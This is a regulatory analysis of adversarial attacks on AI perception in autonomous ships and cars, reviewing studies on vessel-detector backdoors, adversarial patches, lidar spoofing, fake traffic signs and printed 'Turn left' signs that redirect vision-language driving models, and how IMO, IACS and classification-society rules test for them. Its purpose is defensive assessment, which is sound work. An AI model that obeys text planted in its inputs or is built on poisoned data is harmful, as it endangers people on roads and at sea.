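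The other attacks were less convincing. Small pixel changes cut the network's confidence in one boat from 0.82 to below the 0.3 needed for a detection, but an attacker at sea would have to alter the live camera feed, at up to 60 frames a second. Changing a single pixel, which has fooled networks on tiny images, was much less effective on Bauza's sharper pictures. Walter and colleagues consider patches one of the most likely threats, and a patch did hide a vessel, but they added it to the image digitally and the network's initial confidence in the vessel was only 0.57. They give no success rate over repeated trials for any of the attacks, so the study shows that the backdoor can work on the water but not how reliably. Their advice includes adding other types of sensor, so that an attacker has to deceive several at once.

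### Road signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial road-sign classification system, using altered speed-limit signs. For years afterwards, most researchers tested their patches on academic networks and could only guess how the patches would affect a production car.

Researchers at the 2025 NDSS computer security symposium presented the first large-scale test of published traffic-sign attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not transfer well to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested.

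One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, a patch has to work in practically every image from the moment the sign becomes visible. Academic tests that measure the share of images in which the network misses the sign will overstate the danger, because a patch that works in 90 percent of images may have no effect on the car. Keeping signs in memory should also make it easier to fool the system with a false sign, since a brief false detection may be enough.

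In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that networks classify as road signs. The attack succeeded 83.3 percent of the time on average across different distances, angles and lighting. It succeeded 97 percent of the time against the commercial systems of two leading car brands, tested with two types of sign. In a system-level evaluation, the false signs always triggered unnecessary emergency stops, while earlier attacks never did.

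Ma and colleagues were also careful about what they counted as a deception. They showed people pictures from an earlier image-generator attack, and 68 percent of participants saw ordinary traffic signs in them. Such a picture is just a fake stop sign, which would fool human drivers too.

The 97 percent result covers only two brands and one kind of attack, so it does not overturn the 2025 finding. It still makes a low average across commercial cars poor reassurance, because an attacker needs only one method that works on the target car, and the attacks improved within a year.

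Networks that can read are vulnerable to a cruder attack using printed signs. The Decoder describes experiments by Burbano and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on vision-language models, which take in both images and text. In one, a sign reading "Turn left" led a driving model to start a turn even though it had recognised pedestrians in the way. In another, a sign reading "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car fooled a drone's tracking system that was looking for a police car. Attacks on that system succeeded 95.5 percent of the time. The team also made the method work on a real robotic vehicle. According to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, this is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. The danger will depend on how many developers let such models influence driving decisions.

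### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

Spoofing a lidar requires precise aim and, for many attacks, exact timing. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes such attacks as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, and until recently experiments supported this. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report that the fastest earlier test they could find involved a target moving at 5 km/h.

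For their own test, also presented at NDSS in 2025, they built a roadside device that tracks a car's lidar and keeps a laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. A human drove the target car along a private road towards a person standing two metres outside the lane, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. The attack was meant to remove the person from the lidar's measurements. The team tried one method on a Livox lidar and a more elaborate one on a Hesai lidar with pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether returning light came from the lidar itself. The table gives the results at 60 km/h, alongside how often the detector missed the person without an attack.

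| Distance to the person | Livox: attack success | Livox: missed without attack | Hesai: attack success | Hesai: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

The Livox result is strong because the person was almost always missing down to 20 metres, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The Hesai result is weaker than its 100 percent figures suggest, because at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the person about as often without the attack.

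No software was driving in those runs. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without the attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at a speed limited to 5 km/h. A false wall also made the vehicle stop when it was travelling at 15 km/h. Neither test covered the case that matters most, a self-driving car under attack at full speed, although it is reasonable to infer from the two together that the attack would work there. The team had to assume a flat, straight road and describes its equipment as costly. It warned several companies that use lidar before publishing, but did not test their vehicles.

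In this test, Autoware detected objects by grouping nearby lidar points, a conventional method that involves no training. The crash therefore did not depend on a neural network, and a rule covering only learned components would not have applied to it.

Sato and colleagues expect the attack's disordered points to be fairly easy to recognise, and suggest that the car could then slow down. Recovering the lost scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites evidence that existing defences against this kind of jamming do not prevent pedestrians from going undetected.

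Other methods avoid some of the difficulty of aiming lasers, but they have been tested under easier conditions. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports 167 successes in 200 attempts on a moving vehicle, from within four metres and below 10 km/h. Mirrors are cheaper, and pulse fingerprinting should do little to stop them because they reflect the lidar's own light. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used a moving mirror to cause errors of up to 6.03 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane, in the position estimate from a recent automotive lidar. The mirror experiments in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used one family of lidars, in dry weather and at low speed.

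### Why results change outside the laboratory

Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed tested attacks using recorded data or simulation, and only some tested them physically. Khan and colleagues also used simulation to demonstrate their own attack, which combines infrared and lidar spoofing to defeat a system that compares readings from different sensors.

An attack's success rate against a detector does not show how often it would cause a crash, because the attack can lose its effect at several points in a real vehicle. The vehicle's neural network may differ from the one used to develop the attack. Dirt, glare and distance blur an adversarial patch. Tracking software may keep track of an object through a few missed images, and another sensor may still detect it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks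 that caused more than 70 percent misdetection in one component did not change the behaviour of the whole driving system.

Researchers also limit their tests for practical reasons. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), on pedestrians who wear patterned T-shirts to make a car stop, kept its vehicle-level tests in simulation because real ones would be expensive and might hurt somebody. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker's car that drives in front of a victim's car and displays patches to lead it to a different destination. The method worked on 34 of 39 simulated routes, but the physical test used a small model car. Nobody has tried these attacks at full scale in public, so the limits of the tests are not evidence that the attacks fail.

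For an assessor, the evidence supports testing the complete vehicle with attacks adapted to it. A manufacturer shows little by reporting that its vehicle withstood older adversarial patches, especially if they were developed against a different network. Professionals consulted for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) said that companies use different criteria for security testing, which makes their systems hard to compare.

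### Incidents at sea and on the road

All the attacks described so far were experiments. Walter and colleagues cite a survey of AI operators suggesting that some adversarial attacks may already have happened outside research, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used a calculated patch or a laser spoofer against a robotaxi or a merchant ship. People have found easier ways to disrupt automated cars. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

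Attacks that deceive ships' navigation, by contrast, are well documented. Satellite-navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the open civilian signals that most ships rely on have traditionally carried no proof of origin. A stronger false signal can take over a receiver, which then reports a wrong position with no sign of a fault. In June 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea near Novorossiysk received positions that placed them at an airport, and the US Maritime Administration issued a warning.

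AIS has a similar weakness because receivers have no built-in way to check the identity or position that a ship broadcasts. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. Anyone who can transmit AIS messages or feed them to a tracking website can fake a ship's voyage without access to the ship.

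Physical harm is harder to attribute to interference. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, and maritime analysts blamed disrupted satellite navigation. A month later, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy interference in the area. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

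False position and AIS signals can also mislead ships that don't use AI. A conventional autopilot that accepts a false position will steer the wrong course, and an officer may make the same mistake. AI changes the consequences mainly by removing people who could notice the error. The crews in the Black Sea could look out of the window and see that their reported position, at an airport, was wrong. On a crewless ship, the software has to compare the reported position with the surroundings itself, and a collision-avoidance network that gives way to a fake ship on AIS may be working as its developers trained it to.

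## International ship rules and what they require of AI

Three layers of international rules determine whether anyone has to test a collision-avoidance network against fake ships. SOLAS and the EU's Marine Equipment Directive are legally binding and cover individual pieces of equipment such as radars. IACS, the association of classification societies, sets software and cyber security requirements that its members apply to new ships. The IMO's MASS Code for autonomous ships is the only one written for ships that can steer themselves, and it is voluntary so far.

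### Equipment approval under SOLAS and the EU directive

The AI radar described earlier had to pass tests based on an IMO performance standard. The IMO's 2004 radar standard sets measurable limits, such as a range error of at most 30 metres or 1 percent of the range scale, whichever is greater, and a bearing error of at most one degree. Navigation equipment is also tested for general resistance to heat, damp, vibration and electromagnetic interference. These tests show that the hardware is robust, but the existing standards do not address training data, as the European Commission has told the IMO.

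Equipment approval does not cover deception either. An AIS receiver passes if it decodes valid messages correctly. A message reporting a fake ship is also validly formatted, so a receiver that displays the ship is working properly.

Approval also depends on whether SOLAS requires ships to carry the equipment. A cargo ship of any size must have a compass, and larger ones need radar and AIS, but SOLAS does not require a program that combines sensor data and chooses a manoeuvre. The maker of such a program can therefore sell it without the approval that these instruments need.

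In May 2026 the IMO approved new guidelines on software maintenance for navigation and communication equipment (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, 2026). Manufacturers do not have to follow them unless a flag state requires it.

### Software tests under E22

IACS writes unified requirements, and each member society puts them into its own rules. For example, the Croatian Register of Shipping's *Rules for the Classification of Ships* (2026) cites the two requirements on cyber resilience. The third revision of E22, the requirement on software (IACS, *Computer-based systems*, 2023), applies to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024.

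E22 sorts systems into three categories by what could happen if they failed. A failure in category III, which includes steering control, could be dangerous immediately. A failure in category II, such as fuel treatment, could become dangerous eventually. A failure in category I should not be dangerous, and the classification society normally does not check these systems. IACS gives closed-circuit television as an example of category I. But the category depends on the system's role in the particular ship, so a camera that feeds a collision-avoidance system would belong in a higher one. Someone has to notice the camera's new role for it to be reclassified.

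For categories II and III, the supplier tests the software and then the whole system. The society approves the programme for a factory acceptance test, and a surveyor witnesses the test. Two more rounds of witnessed tests follow on board, first with the system connected to the ship's machinery and then with all the ship's systems working together.

E22 covers robustness, which IACS defines as "the ability to respond to abnormal inputs and conditions". The supplier must verify it with black-box tests, changing the inputs and observing the outputs. Stach and colleagues proposed much the same approach for AI, and it works on both neural networks and hand-written code. However, E22 does not require test data kept out of training or a minimum number of test cases. Testers record each acceptance test as passed or failed, which suits an alarm better than a detector expected to miss some objects.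 The classification society receives the supplier's robustness results only if it asks for them.

E22 is more useful when software changes. Before an update, the supplier must analyse what it could affect. After installation, tests must show that the change works and has not harmed anything else, and it must be possible to restore the previous version. A retrained network would count as a change. But the impact analysis determines how much testing follows. Retraining can alter any part of a network's behaviour, so a supplier who expects little to change may test too little. Surveyors generally check the records at the next annual survey, when the new network may already have been steering the ship for months.

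The AI radar falls outside E22, which excludes systems that come under statutory rules. IACS gives the navigation systems required by SOLAS as an example. Whether E22 covers a collision-avoidance program is less clear. SOLAS does not require such a program, so the exclusion may not apply. But E22 covers only functions that are subject to classification requirements, and a classification society may have none for automated collision avoidance unless the owner asks for an autonomy notation.

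### Cyber resilience under E26 and E27

Two further requirements deal with cyberattacks. E26, set out in IACS's *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), covers the ship as a whole, and E27 covers its individual systems. E26 applies to passenger ships on international voyages and to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, again with building contracts from 1 July 2024. Unlike E22, it includes legally required navigation systems.

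Its definition of a cyber incident is broad enough to cover spoofing, such as a fake ship on AIS. An incident is an event that results from an "offensive manoeuvre", affects an onboard computer system, and harms the system or the information it processes.

The tests are much narrower than the definition. Before delivery, the shipyard usually has to demonstrate the ship's protections to the classification society. It shows that firewalls separate the network zones, floods the network with traffic, and tries the anti-malware software on a harmless test file. It also shows that unauthorised devices can't connect, that remote users need more than a password, and that abnormal traffic sets off an alarm.

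A fake AIS message would get through all of these protections because it arrives by radio through an approved receiver, crosses the firewall as permitted traffic and contains no malware. An adversarial patch on another vessel's hull is even further from what the tests cover, since it reaches the system as ordinary light through a camera.

Poisoning, which the Plymouth team carried out with a USB device, is a different case because the attack happens ashore. E26 has rules for removable media on the ship, but by then the poisoning has already altered the network's weights, and a malware scanner would not flag them. E27 is more relevant. According to ABS's *IACS UR E27 Cybersecurity Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, suppliers must submit documents on their secure development process, which an assessor could use to ask who had access to the training data. ABS also says the supplier does not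 need a certified testing organisation for the security tests.

E27, IACS's *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), excludes "the functionality of the software" and leaves it to E22. This creates a gap for the AI radar. E26 brings the radar into the cyber rules, but E22 excludes it because it is statutory equipment, and the statutory standard tests range and bearing. Each exclusion makes sense because it stops two bodies from checking the same thing, but together they leave nobody clearly responsible for finding out whether an attacker can fool the classifier.

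### Who the MASS Code covers

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. Its provisions use "should" throughout, and flag states decide whether to apply them, but can make compliance a condition of approving a ship. A mandatory version will not enter into force before 2032, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), and in the meantime the IMO plans to collect data from ships in operation.

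The Code applies to cargo ships but not to passenger ships or warships, so it covers neither an autonomous ferry nor the naval craft in the Plymouth test. Governments are invited to apply it to cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. The Code applies only where the flag state considers the other rules impracticable or insufficient. It can apply to a single autonomous function on a ship with a full crew.

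It is not entirely clear from the definitions whether software that only advises the crew counts as autonomous. A process is autonomous if it determines "control actions" without human intervention, and IMO counts the analysis of information as a control action. Read literally, this definition would include a radar classifier that labels echoes for an officer. However, the preamble states that more automation does not by itself make a ship autonomous, which suggests a narrower reading.

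The IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), describes the ships as "AI-enabled", but the Code itself never mentions AI, machine learning or training data. This is at least partly deliberate, because one of the Code's principles is to be neutral about technology.

### How goals become tests

The Code is goal-based, so it sets safety outcomes and leaves the applicant to show how the ship meets them. Some of its principles apply to every autonomous ship. For particular functions, it also sets a goal, functional requirements and usually some expected performances. In the navigation chapter, the goal is safe navigation. One functional requirement is that the navigation system maintains adequate situational awareness, and one expected performance is that it continuously analyses the situation and predicts what will happen next.

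The chapter has no equivalent of the radar standard's 30 metres. It sets no minimum distance for detecting a small boat and no maximum rate of missed vessels. The applicant and the flag state agree on the evaluation criteria, which should ensure the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

Approval has five steps: a preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant starts with a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do, where it will sail, what its limits are and what people will do. A risk assessment follows, then a verification and validation plan, which sets out how the applicant will test the ship and its systems. Simulation can be part of the testing but should not replace full-scale trials.

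The risk assessment has to cover cyber incidents, software failures and "systemic" hazards, among others. IMO defines a systemic failure as one that comes from flaws in the system's structure, including unforeseen interactions, and not only from a malfunctioning component. This definition suits learned behaviour well, because a detector that was not trained on kayaks can miss one even when every part of it works as designed.

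Protective measures should also allow for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. For example, false satellite signals can corrupt the ship's own position data, its electronic chart display and the position it broadcasts on AIS.

### System design and software principles

Most of the principles for systems and software are only a sentence or two long. Systems should work effectively in adverse conditions. Data management should ensure accuracy, integrity and quality. It is unclear whether this covers the data used to train a network or only the data it receives at sea. The ship should keep logs for at least 30 days, including a record of automated decisions, which would help an investigator after a collision.

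One of the Code's more useful provisions for AI is that an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its operational design domain. A neural network can give a confident answer about a scene unlike anything in its training data, so a separate check for unfamiliar conditions would catch some errors that the network can't. The Code does not specify how reliable this check has to be.

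The software principles resemble a list of principles for responsible AI, with headings on explainability, accountability and unintended bias. Under them, methods, "data sources" and design procedures should be auditable, which is the closest thing to a rule on training data. An assessor could use this to request the training images.

The explainability principle is demanding if taken literally, since it applies to all decision-making processes and nobody can fully explain a large neural network. But its stated purpose is to give the relevant staff an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, and a manufacturer could argue that good documentation does this. The principle on bias is a single sentence. A detector trained mostly on large merchant ships might miss small wooden fishing boats, and an assessor could reasonably call that bias, but the Code provides no way to measure it.

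Applicants may use software quality standards to meet these principles. IMO refers to several, including E22 and IEC 61508, but none is specific to AI. The reference to E22 could still help by giving a flag state a reason to require E22's black-box robustness tests for a collision-avoidance program that might otherwise fall outside them.

### Security and human oversight

The Code adds to the existing rules on ship security. The ship should be able to detect intruders, physical attacks and "cyber intrusion or interference". If someone compromises the remote operations centre, the site ashore from which people monitor or control the ship, there should be a way to cut off the centre's control of the ship. The ship then enters a safe state planned in advance, or another control station takes over. The chapter that aims to ensure a reliable connection between ship and shore also requires transmitted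 data to come from authenticated sources.

A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times. The master can be ashore if nobody is on board. The crew or remote operators should be able to understand the AI system's outputs, supervise the system and override it, and should always be ready to take over.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction here, because the Code defines autonomous systems as ones that act without human intervention. Friedman analysed a draft, but the final text keeps both provisions. They are easier to reconcile than Friedman suggests, since a system can run without intervention while someone watches it. It is harder to ensure that the person watching would notice an error. A remote operator may see a fake ship on the same display as the real ones, and the Waymo assistant who misidentified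 a school bus had only one question to answer.

### What the certificates record

A ship that passes receives a MASS Safety Certificate from the flag state or a recognised organisation. An attached record lists the ship's autonomous functions, their limits, the planned safe states and any permitted departures from other rules. A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. During trials, a provisional certificate can allow a ship to operate in a set area for a set period.

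The full certificate attests that the autonomous functions "have been demonstrated to be safe", a much stronger statement than a class certificate makes. Yet the form has no field for a measured failure rate or for the version of a trained network.

Retraining may not trigger a full reassessment either. The Code calls for an extra survey after major modifications, which can include updates that may affect the software's compatibility, security and stability. The applicant should also review the concept of operations after a software change. But the provision on changes during operation calls for repeating the affected part of the risk assessment only if the concept of operations changes. Retraining a detector that does the same job in the same waters might not change the concept of operations.

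### A fake ship on a crossing course

Suppose a crewless cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage has a MASS Safety Certificate. Its learned collision-avoidance system combines AIS, radar and cameras. One night, an attacker transmits AIS messages for a nonexistent tanker crossing from the ship's starboard side. The international collision regulations require a power-driven ship to keep out of the way of another that crosses from starboard, so the system turns the ship right, towards a shoal. No part of the system has malfunctioned, and nobody has broken into its network.

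Several provisions of the MASS Code might have made an assessor test for this.

| Provision | What it requires | Would it lead to a test with fake ships? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 7, risk assessment | Analysis of hazards, including cyber incidents | Only if the applicant includes false targets |
| 9.3 and 10.6, robustness | Good performance in adverse and varied conditions | Probably not, since weather and traffic would satisfy it |
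| 12.5, access control | Means of detecting cyber intrusion or interference | Perhaps, if the assessor counts false radio messages as interference |
| 16.4.3, collision avoidance | Avoiding action that does not create another intolerable risk | It could lead to a test of the turn towards the shoal, but not of whether the tanker exists |
| 17.2.10, connectivity | Data from authenticated sources | Probably not, since the chapter concerns the link to shore |
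| Annex 1, paragraph 2.7 | A test plan that considers "incorrect and unexpected inputs" | Yes, on a literal reading |

The last provision gives an assessor the best basis for such a test, because a message about a tanker that does not exist is clearly an incorrect input. But a manufacturer could also meet it with damaged messages, missing data and a ship that appears to travel at 300 knots. Software can reject those inputs because they look wrong, but the attacker's message looks valid. The provision only requires the plan to take incorrect inputs into account, and sets no minimum number of attempts or pass mark. The flag state approves the plan, so whether spoofing is tested depends on whether its assessor thinks of it.

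The provision on collision avoidance offers some protection against fake ships, even if nobody considers that threat. A system that checks each planned turn against the chart should not run aground to avoid a tanker, real or fake. But it might stop or turn the other way, so an attacker could still delay the ship.

From 1 January 2028, ships may carry a newer radio system called VDES in place of AIS, and IMO expects its authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. DNV notes that carrying VDES is voluntary. Ships will therefore have to accept unauthenticated AIS messages for years to track the vessels that still use AIS.

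### Whether broad duties already cover AI

The rules arguably do not need to mention AI, because a duty to assess every serious risk would not go out of date as quickly as a list of known attacks. Shipping companies already have such broad duties. According to IACS's *Cyber Systems Position Paper* (2024), an IMO resolution encourages flag states to ensure that companies' safety management systems address cyber risk, starting with the first annual check after 1 January 2021. IMO's *Guidelines on maritime cyber risk management* (2026) offer high-level recommendations for doing so. The MASS Code adds its own risk assessment, and after years of spoofing in the Black Sea, a competent assessor should expect false signals there.

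A system that can't check an AIS signal against the surroundings, as an officer on the bridge can, is less safe than a conventional ship, and a flag state could refuse it on that ground alone. The Code also requires ships to follow the collision regulations, which forbid assumptions based on "scanty information". A turn based on a single AIS signal, with nothing on radar or camera, would be hard to defend under that rule.

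The Code's wording supports much of this case for learned behaviour. Its provisions on systemic hazards, the operational design domain and full-scale trials all apply to a neural network, and a careful assessor could use them to demand good evidence. But the Code does not require that evidence to include a measured error rate or tests on data kept out of training, so an assessor who didn't know to ask for these could approve the ship without them.

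The case is weaker for deception. Most of the security provisions concern people who gain access to the ship, its network or the remote centre, but an attacker with a radio transmitter needs no such access. The Code's goal-based form does not fully explain why it lacks a specific test, because E26 is also goal-based and still requires tests that flood the network with traffic from inside each segment. The Code could have required tests with false AIS and radar targets in a sentence of similar length.

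Without such a sentence, two flag states could examine the same collision-avoidance system and reach different conclusions. If the ship changes flag, its MASS certificate lapses and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies. An owner whose system has failed one state's spoofing test could therefore register the ship with a state that does not run such a test.

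## What classification societies ask of AI in their own rules and guidance

When a classification society tests a collision-avoidance system for a flag state, its engineers use the society's own documents to decide what to check. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025), from the French society Bureau Veritas, deals specifically with learned components. It is a guidance note, so owners don't have to follow it. It covers a component's whole life, from the first description of its task to retraining at sea.

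### Operating context and human oversight

An assessment under the guidance centres on the society's review of 18 documents written by the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who adapts and operates it. In the audit that Stach and colleagues proposed, the auditor would also run the system on new data.

The first document describes the operating context. In Bureau Veritas's example, a system that avoids collisions and plans routes needs visibility of more than two nautical miles, data coverage of at least 90 percent from its sensors and a live connection to shore. The document also lists foreseeable misuse, such as running the system without human supervision.

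The deployer then describes what happens when conditions get worse. If one sensor fails, the system enters a degraded state, switches to a simpler model and slows the ship down. If several sensors fail, it enters a fall-back state and people take manual control. If the fall-back measures also fail, it enters a contingency state, which includes an emergency shutdown. Only failures or bad weather trigger these changes, so a ship with no failures that receives AIS messages for a nonexistent tanker on a clear night would count as being in its normal state.

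The deployer also has to place the system on a scale of automation:

| Level | What the learned system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Takes no action | Controls all operations |
| A1 | Offers analyses, forecasts or recommendations | Decides and acts |
| A2 | Carries out tasks and decisions | Approves each decision |
| A3 | Acts without approval | Receives information on every decision and action |
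| A4 | Acts without approval | Receives information only in an emergency |

These labels are easy to confuse with those in IEC TR 5469, where A1 means that AI can make automated decisions. They can also be hard to apply. In one of its own examples, Bureau Veritas puts a system that recommends maintenance at A0, although by definition recommendations belong at A1.

A second scale, from H1 to H4, measures human oversight. At H1, a person starts every action. At H2, the system starts actions while a person watches and can step in. At H3, a person can step in but does not monitor the system. At H4, people intervene only after an incident. A matrix shows which levels of automation and oversight are compatible. In the example of the crewless ship and the fake tanker, a remote operator would have some chance of questioning the turn towards the shoal at H2, but none at H4.

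### Risks and training data

For each risk, the guidance calls for a description of the hazard, its causes, its consequences, the measures against it and, if possible, its severity. The list does not include likelihood or, for an attack, feasibility, which Pavlitska and colleagues treat as a basic part of a security analysis. Without likelihood or feasibility, it is hard to tell which risks deserve the most testing.

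An appendix to the guidance gives sample risk assessments with more than two dozen entries. Many are specific to machine learning, such as a training set that does not represent real conditions, or a "silent failure" that sets off no alarm. The only attacks listed involve access to data, including one that extracts private information from the model's outputs. No entry covers poisoned training data or inputs altered to deceive the model, though the guidance defines both.

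The advice on data is more thorough. The provider and deployer should record each dataset's source, size and possible biases. In the example, most of the 50,000 labelled images were taken in daylight, and the AIS tracks include few small vessels. An assessor who reads this knows to check how well the system detects small boats at night.

Bureau Veritas also wants people with relevant expertise to label the images, with cross-checks where practicable, and the training set to be kept separate from the test data. E22 and the MASS Code have no provision for this separation. The Bureau Veritas guidance sets no minimum number of test images and leaves the provider to judge how many night scenes are enough.

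### What the guidance asks on robustness

After training, the provider should evaluate the model on eight dimensions, including performance, "robustness (e.g. adversarial testing, perturbation testing)" and "security (e.g. red teaming)". Adversarial testing is an example here, not a requirement, so a provider could choose perturbation testing instead, add random noise to some images and report the result as robustness. Random noise does far less harm than a deliberate change of the same size, so a good result with noise is weak evidence of how the model would perform under attack.

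Bureau Veritas includes an adversarial test in its sample evaluation report. The test uses the fast gradient sign method, a quick formula for finding pixel changes that can cause a model to make mistakes.

| Sample test | Pass mark | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test data | 0.90 | 0.905 | Not given |
| Accuracy under the adversarial test | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on data unlike the training data | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

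The numbers are illustrative, but they show what a provider might think sufficient. The sample gives no value for ε, the size of the change to each pixel. Without it, the adversarial score means little, because almost any network will pass if the changes are small enough. The lowest scores in both special tests are below the pass marks, so the pass marks seem to apply to the average score. An average is reasonable for weather, which varies by chance, but it is a poor measure of resistance to an attacker, who would look for the conditions in which the model does worst.

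The fast gradient sign method also changes the image digitally, so it does not test a patch on another vessel's hull or a false signal to a sensor, attacks an outsider could carry out more easily. Red teaming could cover these, but the guidance does not list the attacks a red team should try.

The test on unfamiliar data is the more valuable addition because it could reveal a weakness, such as poor detection in fog, that the ordinary test misses.

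The deployer then validates the complete machine learning system with real operating data, including sea trials, tests in each of the four states and tests of whether an operator can take over. Validation also repeats the model evaluation, so the system should undergo robustness and security tests again. The society has to agree to the limits on performance during operation, and it can reject them. For example, Bureau Veritas says it might find a maximum error rate of 0.3 insufficient. That rate would be far too high for collision avoidance, so the word "might" gives assessors too much latitude.

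### Monitoring and retraining

Once the ship is in service, the deployer should monitor the system's inputs and outputs and keep logs. Bureau Veritas gives a sample log for one hour in heavy rain, with an average error rate of 0.064 and an average confidence of 82 percent. The guidance does not explain how the ship would measure the error rate, which requires comparing the detector's output with what was really there.

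Confidence is easier to log because the network outputs it, but it would not reveal the most dangerous kind of error. If a patch hides a vessel from the detector, there is no detection, so there is no confidence score to record. Under the guidance, deployers should also document suspected adversarial attacks, but attacks that nobody suspects would go unrecorded.

The rules for retraining are stricter than those in the MASS Code. Every update should go through each stage of the life cycle again, including data checks and model evaluation. In the sample maintenance report, the deployer installs a retrained detector meant to be better at finding small vessels at night and in fog. The report includes new evaluation and validation results and a reassessment of risk, which an assessor could use to check whether the detector had become worse at something else. However, a new approval is necessary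 only if the change affects the operating context, so the society might not see the results before the ship starts using the new model.

### Whether attacks fall between two documents

The guidance's scope clause weakens much of this. The guidance "does not cover cybersecurity" and refers readers to the society's cyber rules instead. It also excludes language models and the integration of learned components into larger systems.

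Bureau Veritas' *Rules on Cyber Security for the Classification of Marine Units* (NR659, 2024) apply to computer-based systems that depend on software, which is broad enough to include an object detector. Unlike the guidance, these rules are partly compulsory. Ships in the listed categories with building contracts after 1 July 2024 must, as a rule, meet the requirements for the CYBER RESILIENT label. Owners can also ask for a higher notation, CYBER SECURE, with stronger protection of networks and equipment.

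No chapter or section heading in the cyber rules names machine learning or adversarial inputs. The headings include network segmentation, malware protection, access control, remote access and recovery after an incident. The chapter on ship resilience has much the same outline as E26, and E26's tests would not catch a fake AIS message. The CYBER SECURE surveys include penetration tests, but their headings concern networks and remote access. The rules also came out 15 months before the guidance, so Bureau Veritas can hardly have written them to fill gaps in it.

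The two documents therefore seem to leave gaps in their coverage of attacks on a model, and the gaps are larger for some attacks than for others. Small digital changes to an image are the best covered, since the sample evaluation in the guidance tests for them. Poisoning is partly covered. The guidance calls for secure storage of training data and a record of its origin, and the cyber rules have a section on secure development of equipment. An assessor could use these provisions together to investigate who had access to the data, but the guidance does not call for checking the finished model for a hidden trigger.

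The guidance covers adversarial patches and false sensor signals least well, because they bypass ordinary cyber protection. Their effect also depends on how the ship combines its sensors, and the guidance doesn't cover integration. Waymo's first school bus recall showed how much trouble components can cause in combination.

The boundary is less clear than the scope clause suggests. The worked example in the guidance is a whole navigation system that uses radar, cameras and satellite positioning, and one of the validation tests concerns compatibility with "the broader system". A demanding assessor could therefore examine how the parts behave together, but the scope clause also gives assessors grounds to refuse.

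### When ABS's requirements become stricter

ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) are more binding than the Bureau Veritas guidance. Class notations are often optional, but ABS requires its autonomy notations for vessels in its class that have permanently installed autonomous or remote-control functions. An owner can avoid this requirement by classing the ship with another society.

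ABS bases the amount of evidence it requires on how serious a failure would be and how closely a person supervises the function. A failure of collision avoidance is in the most serious category. If an operator on board watches the function continuously, ABS rates it as low risk. If the operator only checks it periodically or responds when alerted, the rating is medium. If there is no operator on board, the rating is high, even with continuous supervision from shore.

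This approach suits an industry in which most automated ships will still involve people. Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, describes in *MASS Momentum* a shift in attention from fully unmanned ships towards a mixture of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. But the low rating assumes that the person watching will notice a mistake in time, and an officer who has seen the system work correctly for months may not be looking for one.

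The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) places its requirements for machine learning under data analytics. At every risk level, the applicant must document the data, define acceptance criteria and submit the evaluation results. ABS also requires the final trained parameters, though little can be learned from them about how a large network behaves. At medium risk, the applicant must also keep records of model versions, monitor performance and define what would trigger retraining.

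When the risk is high, ABS requires the applicant to assess the risks of the learned model itself and evaluate it in simulations as comprehensive as possible. Trials must include sensor damage. ABS accepts that nobody can test all conditions, so the applicant must define the range of conditions in which the model is fit to operate. If the ship leaves that range, the system must raise an alert and, where necessary, take a fail-safe action or hand control to the operator.

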